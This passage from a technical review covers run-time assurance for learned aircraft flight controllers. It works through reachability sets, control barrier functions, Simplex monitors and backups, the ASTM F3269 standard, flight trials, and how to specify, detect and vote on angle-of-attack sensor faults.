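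Finer grids are still slow. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) reports more than 38 hours of computation for a three-state car on a racetrack and a 719-megabyte result. A larger case took over 115 hours even on a coarser grid. These times are consistent with those of Weekly and Bayen, because the 719-megabyte file probably holds around a hundred million numbers and the two groups used different software and problems.

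Other researchers avoid the grid. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) estimates the value function from random samples and ran a pursuit game with 45 state variables, for which a grid would need about 10⁹⁰ cells. It claims scalability for this case but "not certified accuracy", because there is no reference solution to compare it with. *DeepReach* (2020) trains a neural network to approximate the value function, and *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) aims to add guarantees to the result. Without such guarantees, the learned value function is a second unverified network alongside the learned controller.

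### Control barrier functions

With a control barrier function, the designer proposes a safe set and then proves that the aircraft can stay in it. The set consists of all states where a chosen function h(x) is zero or more. For h to qualify, every state in the set must have an available command u that satisfies:

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γ h(x)

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and γ is a positive constant. Autenrieb (2025), in *Quadratic Programming Approach to Flight Envelope Protection Using Control Barrier Functions*, allows a more general function in place of γh, as long as it increases with h and equals zero when h does.

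The condition keeps the aircraft in the set because it tightens as h shrinks. h may fall quickly deep inside the set but not at all on the boundary, where h and the right-hand side are both zero. If the condition holds throughout, h(t) never drops below h(0)e^(−γt), which is never negative. The underlying result is Nagumo's theorem: a state cannot leave a set if its motion at every boundary point is along the boundary or inward.

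A safety filter built on this condition solves a small optimisation at each update to find the nearest command that satisfies the inequality. On the invented aircraft, the value function above can serve as h, and for a rising angle the condition becomes:

u ≤ 20 (γh/q − 1)

With γ = 4 per second and a rate of 10 degrees per second, the filter allows every command up to 7.5 degrees. At 10 degrees it blocks any further nose-up acceleration, and at 12.5 degrees it allows only full nose-down. A simple switch would do nothing until 12.5 degrees and then reverse the elevator completely. The filter is smoother but starts to interfere 5 degrees earlier. A larger γ moves the angle at which it starts to interfere closer to the boundary.

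Finding a valid h is the hard part. The rate of change of h = 15 − α is −q, which does not contain the command, so this obvious candidate does not work directly. Autenrieb handles such cases with a higher-order barrier function, which adds a condition on the next derivative. For the invented aircraft, this requires q ≤ k(15 − α) for some constant k, so that the permitted rate falls to zero at the limit. When q reaches k(15 − α), the controller must command u ≤ −kq to keep q from exceeding that bound.

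With k = 4 and a rate of 10 degrees per second, the condition requires an acceleration of −40 degrees per second squared, twice what the aircraft can produce. With k = 2, the aircraft can just meet the condition, provided the design also caps the rate at 10 degrees per second, but the backup must then act by 10 degrees instead of 12.5. A reviewer should therefore check which commands the proof allows. Autenrieb's 2025 definition lets the command u take any value and adds the actuator limits later, in the optimisation, which may then have no solution. The 2026 definition by Autenrieb and colleagues requires a command within the actuator's range from the start.

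The two papers compare barrier functions with older ways of protecting an envelope. One older method clips the target given to the flight controller, for example limiting it to 15 degrees. This ignores the motion between the present state and the target, so the aircraft can overshoot. Model-based command filters account for this motion but are sensitive to errors in the model.

Autenrieb and colleagues also point out that when a filter changes the actuator command directly, the aircraft no longer responds as it did when the controller was tuned, so stability margins established earlier may not hold. They propose filtering the controller's target instead. A learned controller can use this solution only if it passes targets to a conventional inner controller, because one that moves the control surfaces itself has no target to filter.

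Both papers tested their designs on a simulated missile whose aerodynamic forces grow in proportion to angle of attack. This model has no stall, so the results do not show how the filters behave near stall, the limit that matters most for an airliner. Other researchers have extended the barrier condition to sensor errors or trained neural networks to serve as h.

### Extending a small proven set in flight

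Designers can also prove a small set safe in advance and enlarge it by prediction. *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions* (Abate, Mote and colleagues, 2022) does this for a spacecraft that must keep pointing within a given angle of a target direction. At each update, the protection calculates a box containing every state the spacecraft could reach in a short time under the desired command, for any disturbance within given bounds. It then calculates a series of such boxes under the backup controller. If all the boxes are within the pointing limit and the last lies inside the small proven set, the protection allows the desired command, and otherwise the backup controller takes over.

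The calculation takes about a millisecond for the five-state model, well within the controller's update interval of about a tenth of a second. The researchers tested the approach on a laboratory platform, with a person at a joystick supplying the unsafe commands. The approach is fast because it follows only the recovery from the present state, whereas a grid solver covers all states. But a box is usually larger than the true set of reachable states, so the protection sometimes intervenes needlessly. Hobbs and colleagues add that predictions become more sensitive to noise as the recovery gets longer.

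| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes | Size handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi on a grid | The largest recoverable set, apart from grid error | Accurate model, bounded disturbances, long enough horizon | Weekly and Bayen: four states in 16 ms on a coarse grid |
| Control barrier function | The aircraft stays in the designer's chosen set, which may be much smaller | Accurate model, and an available command at every state | Autenrieb and colleagues: two states |
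| Small proven set with prediction | The backup can always return the machine to the proven set | Accurate model and bounded disturbances | Abate and colleagues: five states in about 1 ms, tested on hardware |
| Sampled value function | Nothing without a separate check | Samples that represent the states that matter | *HJ-Gauss*: 45 states |

For an angle-of-attack protection that needs only two or three states, a grid calculation done before flight is a strong choice, because it shows how much of the recoverable set a simpler design leaves out. The prediction method becomes more attractive when there are more states or the limits change in flight.

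### How the edge shrinks the set

Every guarantee in the table depends on the model of the aircraft. Three kinds of change at the edge of the envelope affect the recoverable set differently.

A change in the limit moves the whole boundary. Ice on a wing lowers its stall angle, and so does retracting its leading-edge slats. If ice lowered the limit on the invented aircraft from 15 to 12 degrees, every angle in the earlier table would fall by 3 degrees. At 10 degrees per second and with an immediate switch, the backup would have to act by 9.5 degrees. A protection still set for a 15-degree limit would not act until 12.5 degrees, after the wing had stalled.

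The faster the aircraft is rotating, the more a loss of control power increases the angle it needs to stop. Suppose that above 10 degrees the disturbed airflow removes 8 of the 20 degrees per second squared of available nose-down acceleration. Stopping a rotation of 10 degrees per second then takes 100/24 = 4.2 degrees instead of 2.5. If the airflow produced a nose-up acceleration of 20 degrees per second squared or more, no command could stop the rise, and every state that leads into that region would drop out of the recoverable set.

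Stall can also make the state description incomplete. After the flow separates, it may not reattach until the angle of attack has fallen well below the point where it separated. Two aircraft with the same angle and rate can then have different lift, depending on what happened a second earlier. A model would need at least one more state variable to represent this, and each added variable would multiply the computation by 100 on a grid with 100 points per axis.

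Damage can combine all these effects. Nabi and colleagues calculated the states that a Cessna Citation II business jet could reach from steady flight, or from which it could return to steady flight, within one second. When the aircraft lost its entire tail, including the elevator, only 0.11 percent of the million points on their grid remained in this set. Even without damage, the set shrank almost linearly with altitude at a constant Mach number, because the control surfaces produce less force in thinner air.

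Designers can update the set when the aircraft changes. Nabi and colleagues propose storing a database of sets for common types of damage and interpolating between them in flight. Lombaerts, Schuet and colleagues, in *On-Line Safe Flight Envelope Determination for Impaired Aircraft*, instead estimate the new envelope during flight and show it to the crew on the main display. Both methods require the aircraft to recognise the damage correctly. Weekly and Bayen argue that a set computed in advance is outdated once the dynamics or disturbances differ from those assumed, but recomputing it quickly does not help if the new model is also wrong.

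The engineer can instead allow for the error beforehand by treating it as part of the opponent's move in the Hamilton-Jacobi game. A related paper, *Safe maneuvering envelope estimation based on a physical approach*, includes uncertainty in the aerodynamic coefficients in this kind of calculation. On the invented aircraft, an unknown acceleration of up to 8 degrees per second squared in either direction would leave 12 for the recovery and add 8 to the learned controller's nose-up command. With the 0.1-second delay, the formula gives 8.0 degrees, and the latest point falls from 10.3 to 7.0 degrees. The engineer has to justify the limit of 8 degrees per second squared, since a smaller one may be unsafe and a larger one makes the protection intervene in ordinary manoeuvres.

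### How a wrong model shows in a test

Overshooting the limit is the clearest sign that the model is wrong, but testers can detect the error earlier. On the invented aircraft, the backup should stop the rise at an angle of α + q²/40. This predicted peak should stay constant during a recovery at full nose-down. If it climbs, the rise is slowing less than the model assumes.

If a recovery starts at 12.5 degrees with a rate of 10 degrees per second, a model that assumes a deceleration of 20 degrees per second squared predicts a peak of 15.0 degrees. If the true deceleration is only 12, the angle after 0.1 seconds is 13.4 degrees, still well inside the limit, but the predicted peak has already risen to 15.4. The angle finally peaks at 16.7. Testers who plot the predicted peak during milder recoveries can find the error without going near the limit, as long as the error is present there too. A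 loss of control power that begins at 10 degrees does not show up in a recovery that peaks at 9. Each test therefore supports the model only up to the angles and rates it reached, so test crews have to move outward in small steps.

The test aircraft also needs reference instruments, because a lagging angle-of-attack probe can make the predicted peak drift in the same way as a modelling error. Larson's F-14 measurements showed how large such lags can be in fast manoeuvres.

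Simulation cannot replace these flights if it uses the same aerodynamic model as the calculation. Nabi and colleagues checked their sets by simulating flights with random control movements, which can reveal errors in the solver but not in the aerodynamic coefficients. In their check, one simulated aircraft returned to steady flight from an angle of attack of 18 degrees, as the set predicted, but only through extreme manoeuvres with new control positions every 0.1 seconds. They concluded that many states in the computed set may not be recoverable in reality, because a pilot could not fly the manoeuvre or because the path exceeds aerodynamic or structural limits. Before any flight, a reviewer can mark the range covered by wind-tunnel and flight data and reject every recovery path that leaves it.

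## Designing the monitor, the switch and the backup controller

Once the designer knows the recoverable set, the protection needs software that checks many times a second whether the aircraft is about to leave it. The two main designs are the Simplex architecture, in which a switch gives control to either the learned controller or the backup controller, and the safety filter, which corrects individual commands.

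### One cycle of Simplex

Seto and colleagues described Simplex in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software safely while the machine is running. Hobbs and colleagues give a version that tests each command before it reaches the actuators:

1. The monitor reads the state estimate and the learned controller's command.
2. From a model of the aircraft, it predicts the state one cycle later if the command goes through.
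3. It checks whether that state is recoverable. It can look the state up in a set computed before flight, or simulate the backup from there and check that the path ends in a small proven set.
4. If the state is recoverable, the switch passes the command on. Otherwise it sends the backup's command.

Suppose the invented aircraft runs this cycle every 0.1 seconds. Its angle of attack is 11 degrees and rising at 10 degrees per second, and the learned controller commands full nose-up. One cycle later, the angle would be 12.1 degrees and the rate 12 degrees per second. The backup would need another 3.6 degrees to stop the rise, so the angle would peak at 15.7 degrees and the monitor would reject the command. With a command of zero acceleration, the angle would peak at 14.5 degrees, so the monitor would accept it.

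If the aircraft starts in a recoverable state, every accepted command and every backup command takes it to another recoverable state, so it stays recoverable. This guarantee holds only if the backup can keep the aircraft in the recoverable set, the model predicts the next state correctly, each check finishes in time, the switch and actuators work, and the state data are correct. If the vane in the example reads 2 degrees low, the monitor still calculates a peak of 14.5 degrees for the zero command and accepts it. The backup takes over one cycle later, but the wing reaches 16.5 degrees.

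### One cycle of a safety filter

A safety filter takes the same state estimate and command, then solves the optimisation described earlier to find the nearest command that satisfies the barrier condition. When the barrier function h and the actuator limits are suitable, this is a quadratic program (it minimises a squared difference under linear constraints), which standard solvers handle quickly.

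When there is only one command, the optimisation reduces to an upper limit on that command. At a measured angle of attack of 9 degrees and a rate of 10 degrees per second, the filter described earlier, with γ = 4, has h = 3.5 and permits nose-up accelerations up to 8 degrees per second squared. It passes a command of 5 unchanged and cuts a command of 20 to 8. If the vane reads 2 degrees low, the true angle is 11 degrees and the true h is 1.5, so the filter should require a nose-down acceleration of at least 8 degrees per second squared, but it still permits a nose-up acceleration of 8.

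The guarantee holds only if the state data are correct and, as with any control barrier function, every state in the safe set has an available command that satisfies the condition. Hobbs and colleagues advise designers to include a backup controller in case the optimisation finds no solution or an unmodelled effect pushes the aircraft out of the set. Sensor failure is another reason for a backup, since a filter cannot evaluate h without a usable state estimate.

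A filter intervenes gradually, so it suits a learned controller that often works near a limit, but engineers also have to verify its solver. Simplex has simpler logic and is easier to test case by case.

### Neural Simplex and black-box Simplex

In the original Simplex architecture, the backup often keeps control after a switch, and nothing corrects the controller that caused the switch. Neural Simplex, which Phan, Grosu and colleagues proposed in 2020, retrains the neural network during operation, using situations in which the monitor switched to the backup, and can then return control to the network. The safety guarantee still comes from the monitor and the backup. Designers should block retraining while any input is suspect, because a failed sensor would make the network learn from states the aircraft was never in.

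Black-box Simplex, as Hobbs and colleagues describe it, removes the need to verify the backup controller. In every cycle, the backup computes a complete recovery path from the state that the learned controller's command would lead to. The monitor checks that the aircraft can fly the path, and that the path stays within the limits and ends in a proven safe set. If the path passes, the monitor stores it and lets the command through. If not, the aircraft follows the last path that passed. The backup can therefore be a neural network or a slow optimiser that sometimes fails, because the aircraft always has a checked path in memory.

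If the vane freezes just after the monitor has accepted a path, the aircraft can fly the stored commands without the vane, because the monitor calculated them from good data. This works only for short recoveries, because without feedback, gusts and modelling errors push the aircraft further off the path every second. The stored commands do not help if the data were already wrong when the monitor checked the path.

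### The industry standard, component by component

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) sets requirements for this architecture and was written mainly for unmanned aircraft. It calls the backup a "recovery function" and uses "complex function" for anything that has not gone through accepted aviation development processes, including a learned controller.

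| Component | Task | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks incoming data for the monitor and backup | Check range and format of unassured data, check consistency of all data, report the quality of each output |
| Safety monitor | Decides which controller is in command | Select exactly one source at a time, and act early enough to stay within the limits |
| Switch | Connects the selected source | Take selections only from the monitor, and always have exactly one source |
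| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft safe | Use only checked data, have a command ready when selected, and stay within the limits |
| Complex function | Flies the aircraft normally | No set level of assurance, though the standard recommends suitable design and testing |

The input manager checks data in two ways. Data conditioning finds values that are out of range or in the wrong format. Dynamic consistency checking compares independently measured quantities using a known model of how they should behave together. The input manager also has to report the update rate, accuracy, precision and delay of every output. A monitor could use these figures to widen its margins when the data get worse.

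Conditioning would not have caught the frozen vanes on the XL Airways and Lufthansa flights, because 4 degrees is a normal angle of attack. It can also hide a fault. ASTM lets the designer drop a bad value, mark it as out of range or force it into range. If the software capped the 50.6-degree spikes on Qantas flight 72 at 30 degrees, it would pass on a plausible-looking value still far above any safe angle, so marking the value as out of range is safer.

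Detecting a frozen vane requires a consistency check, such as comparing the vane's reading with an angle of attack calculated from airspeed, load factor and weight. ASTM requires such checks but lets the designer decide which faults they must catch, how quickly, and how large an error may remain. An "assured" vane can still freeze, because "assured" means only that there is enough evidence of rigour for a component or its data. A reviewer should ask for the list of sensor faults the checks are designed to catch and the largest error that can pass each check.

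The designer must also account for every delay from sensor input to the end of the recovery, and ensure that switching controllers causes no harmful jolt. Avoiding frequent switching and setting an acceptable false-alarm rate are only recommendations.

ASTM defines the protection's coverage as all operating points where at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour and at least one backup can respond. In set notation this is

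D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …)

where each D_RF is the region one backup can handle and each D_M the region one monitor covers. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, wrote about the draft as members of its working group. They explain that the designer has to close any gap in coverage with a new monitor or backup, or else forbid operation there. For degraded inputs, the condition of each sensor should be one of the dimensions. A point at 8 degrees and 250 knots may be covered with three good vanes and uncovered with one.

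Nagarajan and colleagues add that the protecting components need the same assurance level as the function they constrain. If a failure of the learned controller could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch, input manager and backup all have to meet the most demanding level. Run-time assurance thus moves the verification work to these components, which saves effort only if they are much simpler than the learned controller.

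### NASA's machine-checked proof

Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center proved the general Simplex argument in 2024 with PVS, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, treat the learned controller as a black box and reduce the safety of the whole system to three statements about its parts:

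- At the start, the aircraft is safe, and either the monitor's condition for leaving the learned controller in command holds or the aircraft is in a state from which the backup can take over.
- If the aircraft is safe and the last check passed, it stays safe until the next check. If that check fails, the aircraft is in a state from which the backup can take over.
- From any such state, the backup keeps the aircraft safe for as long as it runs.

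If a designer proves all three, the whole system is always safe. A second rule extends this result to systems that return control to the learned controller. A third rule gives conditions under which the backup can bring the aircraft back to the region where the learned controller may fly, but it establishes only that at least one run of the system gets there, not that every run does.

The monitor in this model checks at least once every τ seconds. For example, a fixed-wing drone may have to stay inside a circular airspace, with the learned controller allowed to fly it only within a smaller inner circle. Outside the inner circle, the backup turns the drone until it points at the centre and then flies it straight back. The ring between the two circles has to be at least as wide as the distance flown between checks plus twice the turning radius. If the drone's speed is at most 20 metres per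 second in each horizontal direction, it can cover 14 metres in a half-second interval. At a turn rate of 0.2 radians per second, the turning radius is up to 141 metres, so the ring has to be about 297 metres wide.

The model includes no measurement error. If satellite navigation places the drone 30 metres closer to the centre than it is, the backup starts 30 metres too far out, and the ring needs that much extra width. The backup also calculates how long to turn from the position and velocity at the moment of the switch. It therefore doesn't have to detect exactly when the nose points at the centre, but an error in those initial values affects the whole return. The proof therefore covers only the logic of switching under delayed checks.

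A reviewer should read the statement that the computer checked, as well as the article about it. In another example, one drone must stay at least a distance D behind a second. Let ΔV be the difference between the highest and lowest permitted speeds, A the braking deceleration and τ the time between checks. The switching distance printed in the article simplifies to D + ΔV²/(2A) − Aτ²/2, which shrinks as the checks become less frequent, but it should grow. With ΔV = 10 metres per second, A = 5 metres per second squared and τ = 1 second, the formula gives 7.5 metres beyond D, but a drone that closes at 10 metres per second for a second and then brakes needs 20. This is probably a slip in the article, and the published proof files may have the correct condition.

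In the same example, formal proof uncovered a design requirement. Slagel and colleagues found that the safety proof needed an upper limit on the time between checks, τ ≤ ΔV/A, which determines how often the system must sample its sensors.

### When to switch and when to hand back

A late switch gives the learned controller more freedom but relies more on accurate data. If the backup has several recovery manoeuvres, the monitor can wait until only one of them would still work. Hobbs and colleagues describe this as a popular way to avoid unnecessary interventions. But the protection then acts when there is the least room for a wrong reading. On an aircraft with degraded inputs, the monitor should switch while at least two manoeuvres would still work.

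Returning control to the learned controller too soon causes chattering, which is rapid switching between the two controllers. Suppose the backup on the invented aircraft has just stopped the rise in angle of attack at 14.5 degrees, and the learned controller still commands full nose-up. The monitor predicts a peak of 14.7 degrees and accepts the command. In the next cycle, it predicts 15.3 degrees and rejects it. The elevator command then keeps reversing between full up and full down every one or two tenths of a second, with the aircraft just below the stall. The angle never passes 15 degrees, so the proof still holds, but the reversals would wear the actuators quickly and might damage the structure.

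The usual fix is to require a larger safety margin for returning control to the learned controller than for switching away from it. The example aircraft might return control only when the angle is below 10 degrees and has stopped rising. The designer can also latch the backup, which keeps it in command until a separate release condition is met. Auto GCAS continues its recovery until the aircraft is clear of the terrain, and other systems need a person to reset them.

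The condition for returning control to the learned controller should depend on why the monitor switched. After an ordinary approach to the limit, automatic return is reasonable. After a sensor fault, a normal reading is weak evidence that the sensor has recovered. On Qantas flight 72, for example, the faulty unit caused a second pitch-down less than three minutes after the first. The Auto GCAS requirements let the system leave its failed state when the failure is gone, which is sensible with a pilot on board. A learned controller, however, should not regain command just because a suspect sensor looks normal again. If the controller has internal memory, the system should also reset it before returning control, since it may reflect commands that the aircraft never carried out.

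Limits can conflict. For example, lowering the nose prevents a stall but may bring the aircraft too close to the ground. Hobbs and colleagues compare two solutions. An integrated system accounts for all the limits together and can find a better manoeuvre, but it costs much more to develop. A modular system has a separate monitor for each limit and responds to the most critical one first. Each part is easier to verify, but the aircraft may break a less critical limit, such as the edge of its permitted airspace, while avoiding the ground.

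### Limiting the learned controller's authority

The monitor has to allow for the worst command the learned controller could give before the next check, so limiting that command makes the safe region larger. On the invented aircraft, with a rate of 10 degrees per second and a delay of 0.1 seconds, limiting nose-up commands to 5 degrees per second squared lets the backup wait until 11.2 degrees instead of 10.3. Limiting the angle's rate of increase to 5 degrees per second helps more, because the backup can then wait until 13.2 degrees even with the full command range.

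These limits are especially useful when a vane fails, because capping the commanded acceleration needs no sensor and capping the pitch rate needs only gyroscopes. Neither can keep the angle of attack below 15 degrees indefinitely, because a slow rise also ends in a stall, but both allow more time to detect the fault. They also make the aircraft less agile, so a designer could apply the tight limits only when the input manager reports that the data have become less reliable, provided that the controller was trained or tested with them.

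### A backup that does not need the failed sensor

A monitor may switch to the backup because the aircraft is near a limit or because a sensor appears faulty. A backup that works well in the first case can be dangerous in the second. Suppose the vanes on the invented aircraft freeze at 4 degrees. The input manager detects that the readings no longer match the aircraft's motion, and the monitor switches to a backup that holds an angle of attack of 8 degrees. The backup uses the same vanes, so it keeps raising the nose because the reading stays at 4 degrees. Even at a gentle acceleration of 2 degrees per second squared, the angle of attack would pass 15 degrees in 3.3 seconds. The switch would then cause a stall, even though the fault was correctly detected.

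ASTM requires the backup to use only data that have passed through the input manager. It does not require the backup to use different sensors from the monitor, although it recommends that designers consider whether each backup will be available, and that a backup report when it cannot provide a command. If the monitor knows which inputs each backup depends on, it can choose one that still works. For the invented aircraft, the choices might be:

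| Reason for the switch | Data still trusted | Suitable backup |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted peak above 15 degrees | All | Full nose-down until the rise stops, then hold a lower angle |
| Vanes frozen or in disagreement | Gyroscopes, pitch attitude, engine power | Hold a pitch attitude and power setting known to give safe flight |
| Gyroscopes failed | Vanes | Lower the nose early, using a rate calculated from successive vane readings |
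| Learned controller stops responding | All | Hold a safe angle and speed |

Pitch and power can keep an aircraft near a safe angle of attack in steady air, just as the handbook values kept the Lufthansa crew near a safe airspeed. They cannot hold the angle precisely, because it also depends on the direction of flight, and a strong gust can change it without changing the pitch. The target angle should therefore be well inside the envelope. If the vanes fail when the wing is already close to stall, the aircraft first needs a nose-down manoeuvre of limited strength and duration, based on the last reading the monitor accepted as valid.

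Designers often include a human as the last backup. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a proposed machine-learning autopilot with an automatic backup that takes over first. A pilot can then disconnect the autopilot or move the controls directly. They also describe a German project for a pilotless cargo drone that uses run-time assurance to enforce a geographic boundary. If the drone crosses the boundary, the system ends the flight, which is acceptable because the drone flies over unpopulated areas. Ending the flight is simple and needs few sensors, but it is unsuitable for an aircraft that carries people.

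### What flight trials have tested

Auto GCAS has the strongest operational record of the systems here. It entered service on the F-16 in 2014, and engineers have since adapted the idea to general aviation aircraft and drones. It always recovers the aircraft with a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up, so engineers could check the maneuver in advance and pilots know what to expect. Its requirements rank doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second and preventing collisions third. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to its acceptance. One pilot in a study of the system said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch it off.

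Hardware and software tests monitor Auto GCAS for single failures that could affect it. Such monitoring can include checking that values are reasonable and that components are still sending "heartbeat" signals, which show that they are running. The design thus accounted for sensor faults, but the rescues show only that the system works with good data and a human as the primary controller. Auto GCAS also does not start a recovery when the angle of attack is very high or the speed very low, so its record provides little evidence about protection near a stall.

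In 2023, learned controllers flew the X-62A VISTA in mock combat against a piloted F-16. The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight control software, and safety pilots on board could take over. The flights showed that a learned controller can fly aggressive manoeuvres close to another aircraft. Public accounts of the trials do not describe deliberately failed sensors, so the trials are not evidence that envelope protection works with degraded inputs.

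NASA's tests with a modified F-15 in the 2000s came closer to testing faults. The aircraft's neural network adapted the flight controls after a simulated failure in which one half of the horizontal tail stopped moving. Pitch response generally improved, but pilots found a tendency to oscillate in roll. The fault was in a control surface, and the network needed working sensors to detect the fault's effects. Given a false angle-of-attack reading, an adaptive controller could adjust to a change in the aircraft that had not happened.

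Smaller aircraft have a longer record with learned controllers. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an experimental aircraft that flew over two decades with a neural network that learned the differences between the design model and the real aircraft. A safety pilot served as the backup in case of bad behaviour. This arrangement is good for developing a controller, but it gives little evidence about an automatic monitor, because the pilot decided when to intervene using their own eyes and judgement.

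### Can the learned controller stay unverified?

The theoretical case for leaving the learned controller unverified is strong, because the safety proof remains valid after any retraining. The benefits ASTM lists include quicker and cheaper upgrades and the use of commercial components whose source code is unavailable. A regulator may not accept the argument, but it is technically sound as long as the protection works whenever the aircraft needs it.

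One objection is that the monitor may be no simpler than the controller. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge the problem of checking the monitor itself, and note that run-time assurance adds cost, complexity and parts that can fail. They advise against it if a simple controller could do the job or if engineers can exhaustively verify the primary one. For angle of attack, the objection is weak for the switching rule, which takes a few lines of arithmetic. It is stronger for the input manager, which needs an aerodynamic model that is accurate near the stall to recognise two frozen vanes that agree. That model may take more work than the rest of the protection.

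The objection is strongest when the monitor has to interpret images, as it would for an aircraft that taxis by camera. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point out that safety requirements concern objects and the distances between them, whereas a camera delivers pixels. Getting objects and distances from pixels usually takes a neural network. They propose a Simplex layer that checks an explicit description of the scene, but warn that sensor noise and perception errors carry over into that description. A monitor that relies on the description depends on an unverified network, even if its own logic is simple. An independent measurement, such as a position from satellite navigation, would improve the monitor more than a better network reading the same camera.

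Envelope protection cannot make up for a poor controller. ASTM recommends that designers not use run-time assurance as a substitute for good design of the complex function, and Hobbs and colleagues agree. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the learned controller drives the aircraft to its limit once every 100 flight hours, and the protection fails once in every 10,000 times it has to act. The aircraft then leaves its envelope about once in a million hours. To reduce that to once in a billion hours with the same protection, the controller may drive the aircraft to its limit only once in 100,000 hours. Showing that it meets this rate requires evidence about the controller.

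That calculation also assumes that the controller and the protection fail independently. If both use the same faulty vane, they may fail together, and the true risk is then much higher than calculated. The assumption is therefore most reasonable for faults inside the network, such as a strange command in response to correct data, and least reasonable for faults in shared sensors.

A learned controller can be verified in part. Nagarajan and colleagues cite work by Hook and colleagues on autopilots for small aircraft, which found that designers need not treat the complex function entirely as a black box and can take partial credit for assurance work already done on it. For a learned controller with degraded inputs, assurance work should concentrate on how often the controller approaches the limits and what it does when a sensor it shares with the monitor fails, because the protection cannot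 provide assurance on either. If the design leaves the controller flying the aircraft after the protection has shut down, its behaviour in that condition needs to be verified to the same level as the backup's, because it is then acting as the backup.

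## Specifying sensor faults and detecting them in time

The ASTM standard leaves it to the designer to decide which sensor faults the consistency checks must catch. A fault specification records that decision by listing the faults the protection must withstand. The choice of sensors, the detection software and the tests all depend on that specification.

### What a fault specification contains

For each type of fault, the specification gives the size of the error, how long it lasts, how often it occurs and which sensors a single event can affect together. The table below is an example for the vanes of the invented aircraft, where α(t) is the true angle of attack at time t. The largest bias comes from the Lion Air flight, and the largest spike and the spike rate come from the Qantas investigation. The noise figure comes from the simulations in *Augmented Imagefication* (2022), a paper on detecting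 air data faults. The other numbers are placeholders that a real project would replace with figures from tests and service records.

| Fault | Reading | Size | Duration | Rate per hour | Sensors hit together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | α(t) plus a random error | Standard deviation 0.1° | Whole flight | Always present | None, the errors are independent |
| Bias | α(t) + b | b up to 21° either way | Until recalibration | 10⁻⁶ | Vanes calibrated with the same faulty tool |
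| Drift | α(t) + ct | c up to 0.1° per second | Until repair | 10⁻⁶ | Vanes of the same make and age |
| Freeze | The angle at which the vane stuck | Any normal angle | Rest of the flight | 10⁻⁷ | All vanes, through ice or water |
| Spike | A wrong value, then α(t) again | Up to 50.6° | Under 1 second, repeating at any interval | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | All data from one air data unit |
| Delay | α(t − d) | d up to 0.2 seconds | Minutes | 10⁻⁵ | All sensors on one data bus |
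| Dropout | No value | Not applicable | One sample to the rest of the flight | 10⁻⁵ | All sensors on one power supply |
| Arbitrary | Anything | Any | Any | 10⁻⁸ | Any one sensor |

The last column deserves the most attention because it determines whether redundant sensors help. *An Analytical Redundancy Framework for Detecting Common-Cause Failures* lists events that can produce the same fault in several air data sensors: icing, volcanic ash, bird strikes, nesting insects, blocked drains, maintenance errors and manufacturing defects. A reviewer can check each pair of sensors against this list. For instance, buying one vane from a different manufacturer protects against a manufacturing defect but not ice.

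Faults can also combine. In *Towards Run-time Assurance of Advanced Propulsion Algorithms*, Wong, Schierman and colleagues injected six kinds of sensor error into a simulated jet engine, including a constant value with added noise. The simplest freeze check can miss this fault because it looks for a reading that has stopped changing, and a stuck vane's electronics can still produce small fluctuations. Their list also includes a wrong gain, which multiplies the true value and is missing from the table above, but omits spikes, delays and dropouts.

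Software can generate the tests if the specification describes faults as formulas. In *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller*, Bozzano, Fall and colleagues (2026) did this for a public benchmark model of an airliner's autopilot. They wrote formulas for noise and for a reading that decays toward zero, and a model checker generated scenarios that covered the chosen combinations. With one sensor per quantity, the decaying reading always broke the requirements on settling time and final accuracy but never caused an overshoot, so tests that checked only for overshoot would have missed every one of these faults.

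### Voting

Suppose the three vanes on the invented aircraft read 4, 4 and 11 degrees, and 11 is correct. Median voting takes the middle reading, 4, which is wrong. The mean, 6.3 degrees, is also wrong.

The median works well when only one vane is faulty. With readings of 4, 11 and 11, the median is 11, and it would still be 11 if the faulty vane read −30 or 50. If the two good vanes differ slightly, the median lies between their readings or equals one of them. When two faulty vanes agree, the median is their incorrect reading, as on the flights with two frozen vanes.

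Other voting rules have the same limit. If only one pair of readings agrees within a tolerance, the voter that Bozzano and colleagues tested outputs their midpoint, so it too would output 4 for readings of 4, 4 and 11. If all three readings agree, or none do, it outputs the mean. When one sensor of each kind was faulty, the autopilot met all its requirements under both noise and drift.

The published formula's fallback is also weaker than the median. When no two readings agree, it takes the mean, which for readings of 4, 11 and 50.6 degrees is 21.9, while the median is 11. The formula also leaves one case undefined. Suppose the tolerance is 1 degree, two good vanes read 11.4 and 11.0, and a third has drifted down to 10.2. The middle reading agrees with both of the others, but those two differ by 1.2 degrees, so there are two agreeing pairs. A slow drift will often pass through this state,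 so a reviewer should find out what the software outputs there.

### How many faulty sensors a system can tolerate

Let s be the largest number of sensors that may be arbitrarily wrong. (Many papers call this number q, but here q already stands for the rate of rise.) If an aircraft has 2s identical sensors of one quantity, half of them may read 4 and the other half 11, and there is no way to calculate which half is right. With one more sensor, the correct sensors are always a majority. An aircraft therefore needs at least 2s + 1 identical sensors of a quantity, which means three vanes to tolerate one faulty vane and five to tolerate two.

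The same argument covers a mixture of different sensors:

1. Suppose two states, x and x′, both fit the readings, and each requires at most s sensors to be wrong.
2. Take away all the sensors that are wrong under either explanation. There are at most 2s of them, and the remaining readings fit both states.
3. If the remaining sensors are enough to determine the state, x and x′ must be the same.

The converse also holds. Suppose that after removing some group of 2s sensors, the remaining sensors would give the same readings for states x and x′. If half of the removed group reads as it would for x and the other half as it would for x′, either half could be faulty. The general condition is therefore that the state can still be determined after removing any 2s sensors.

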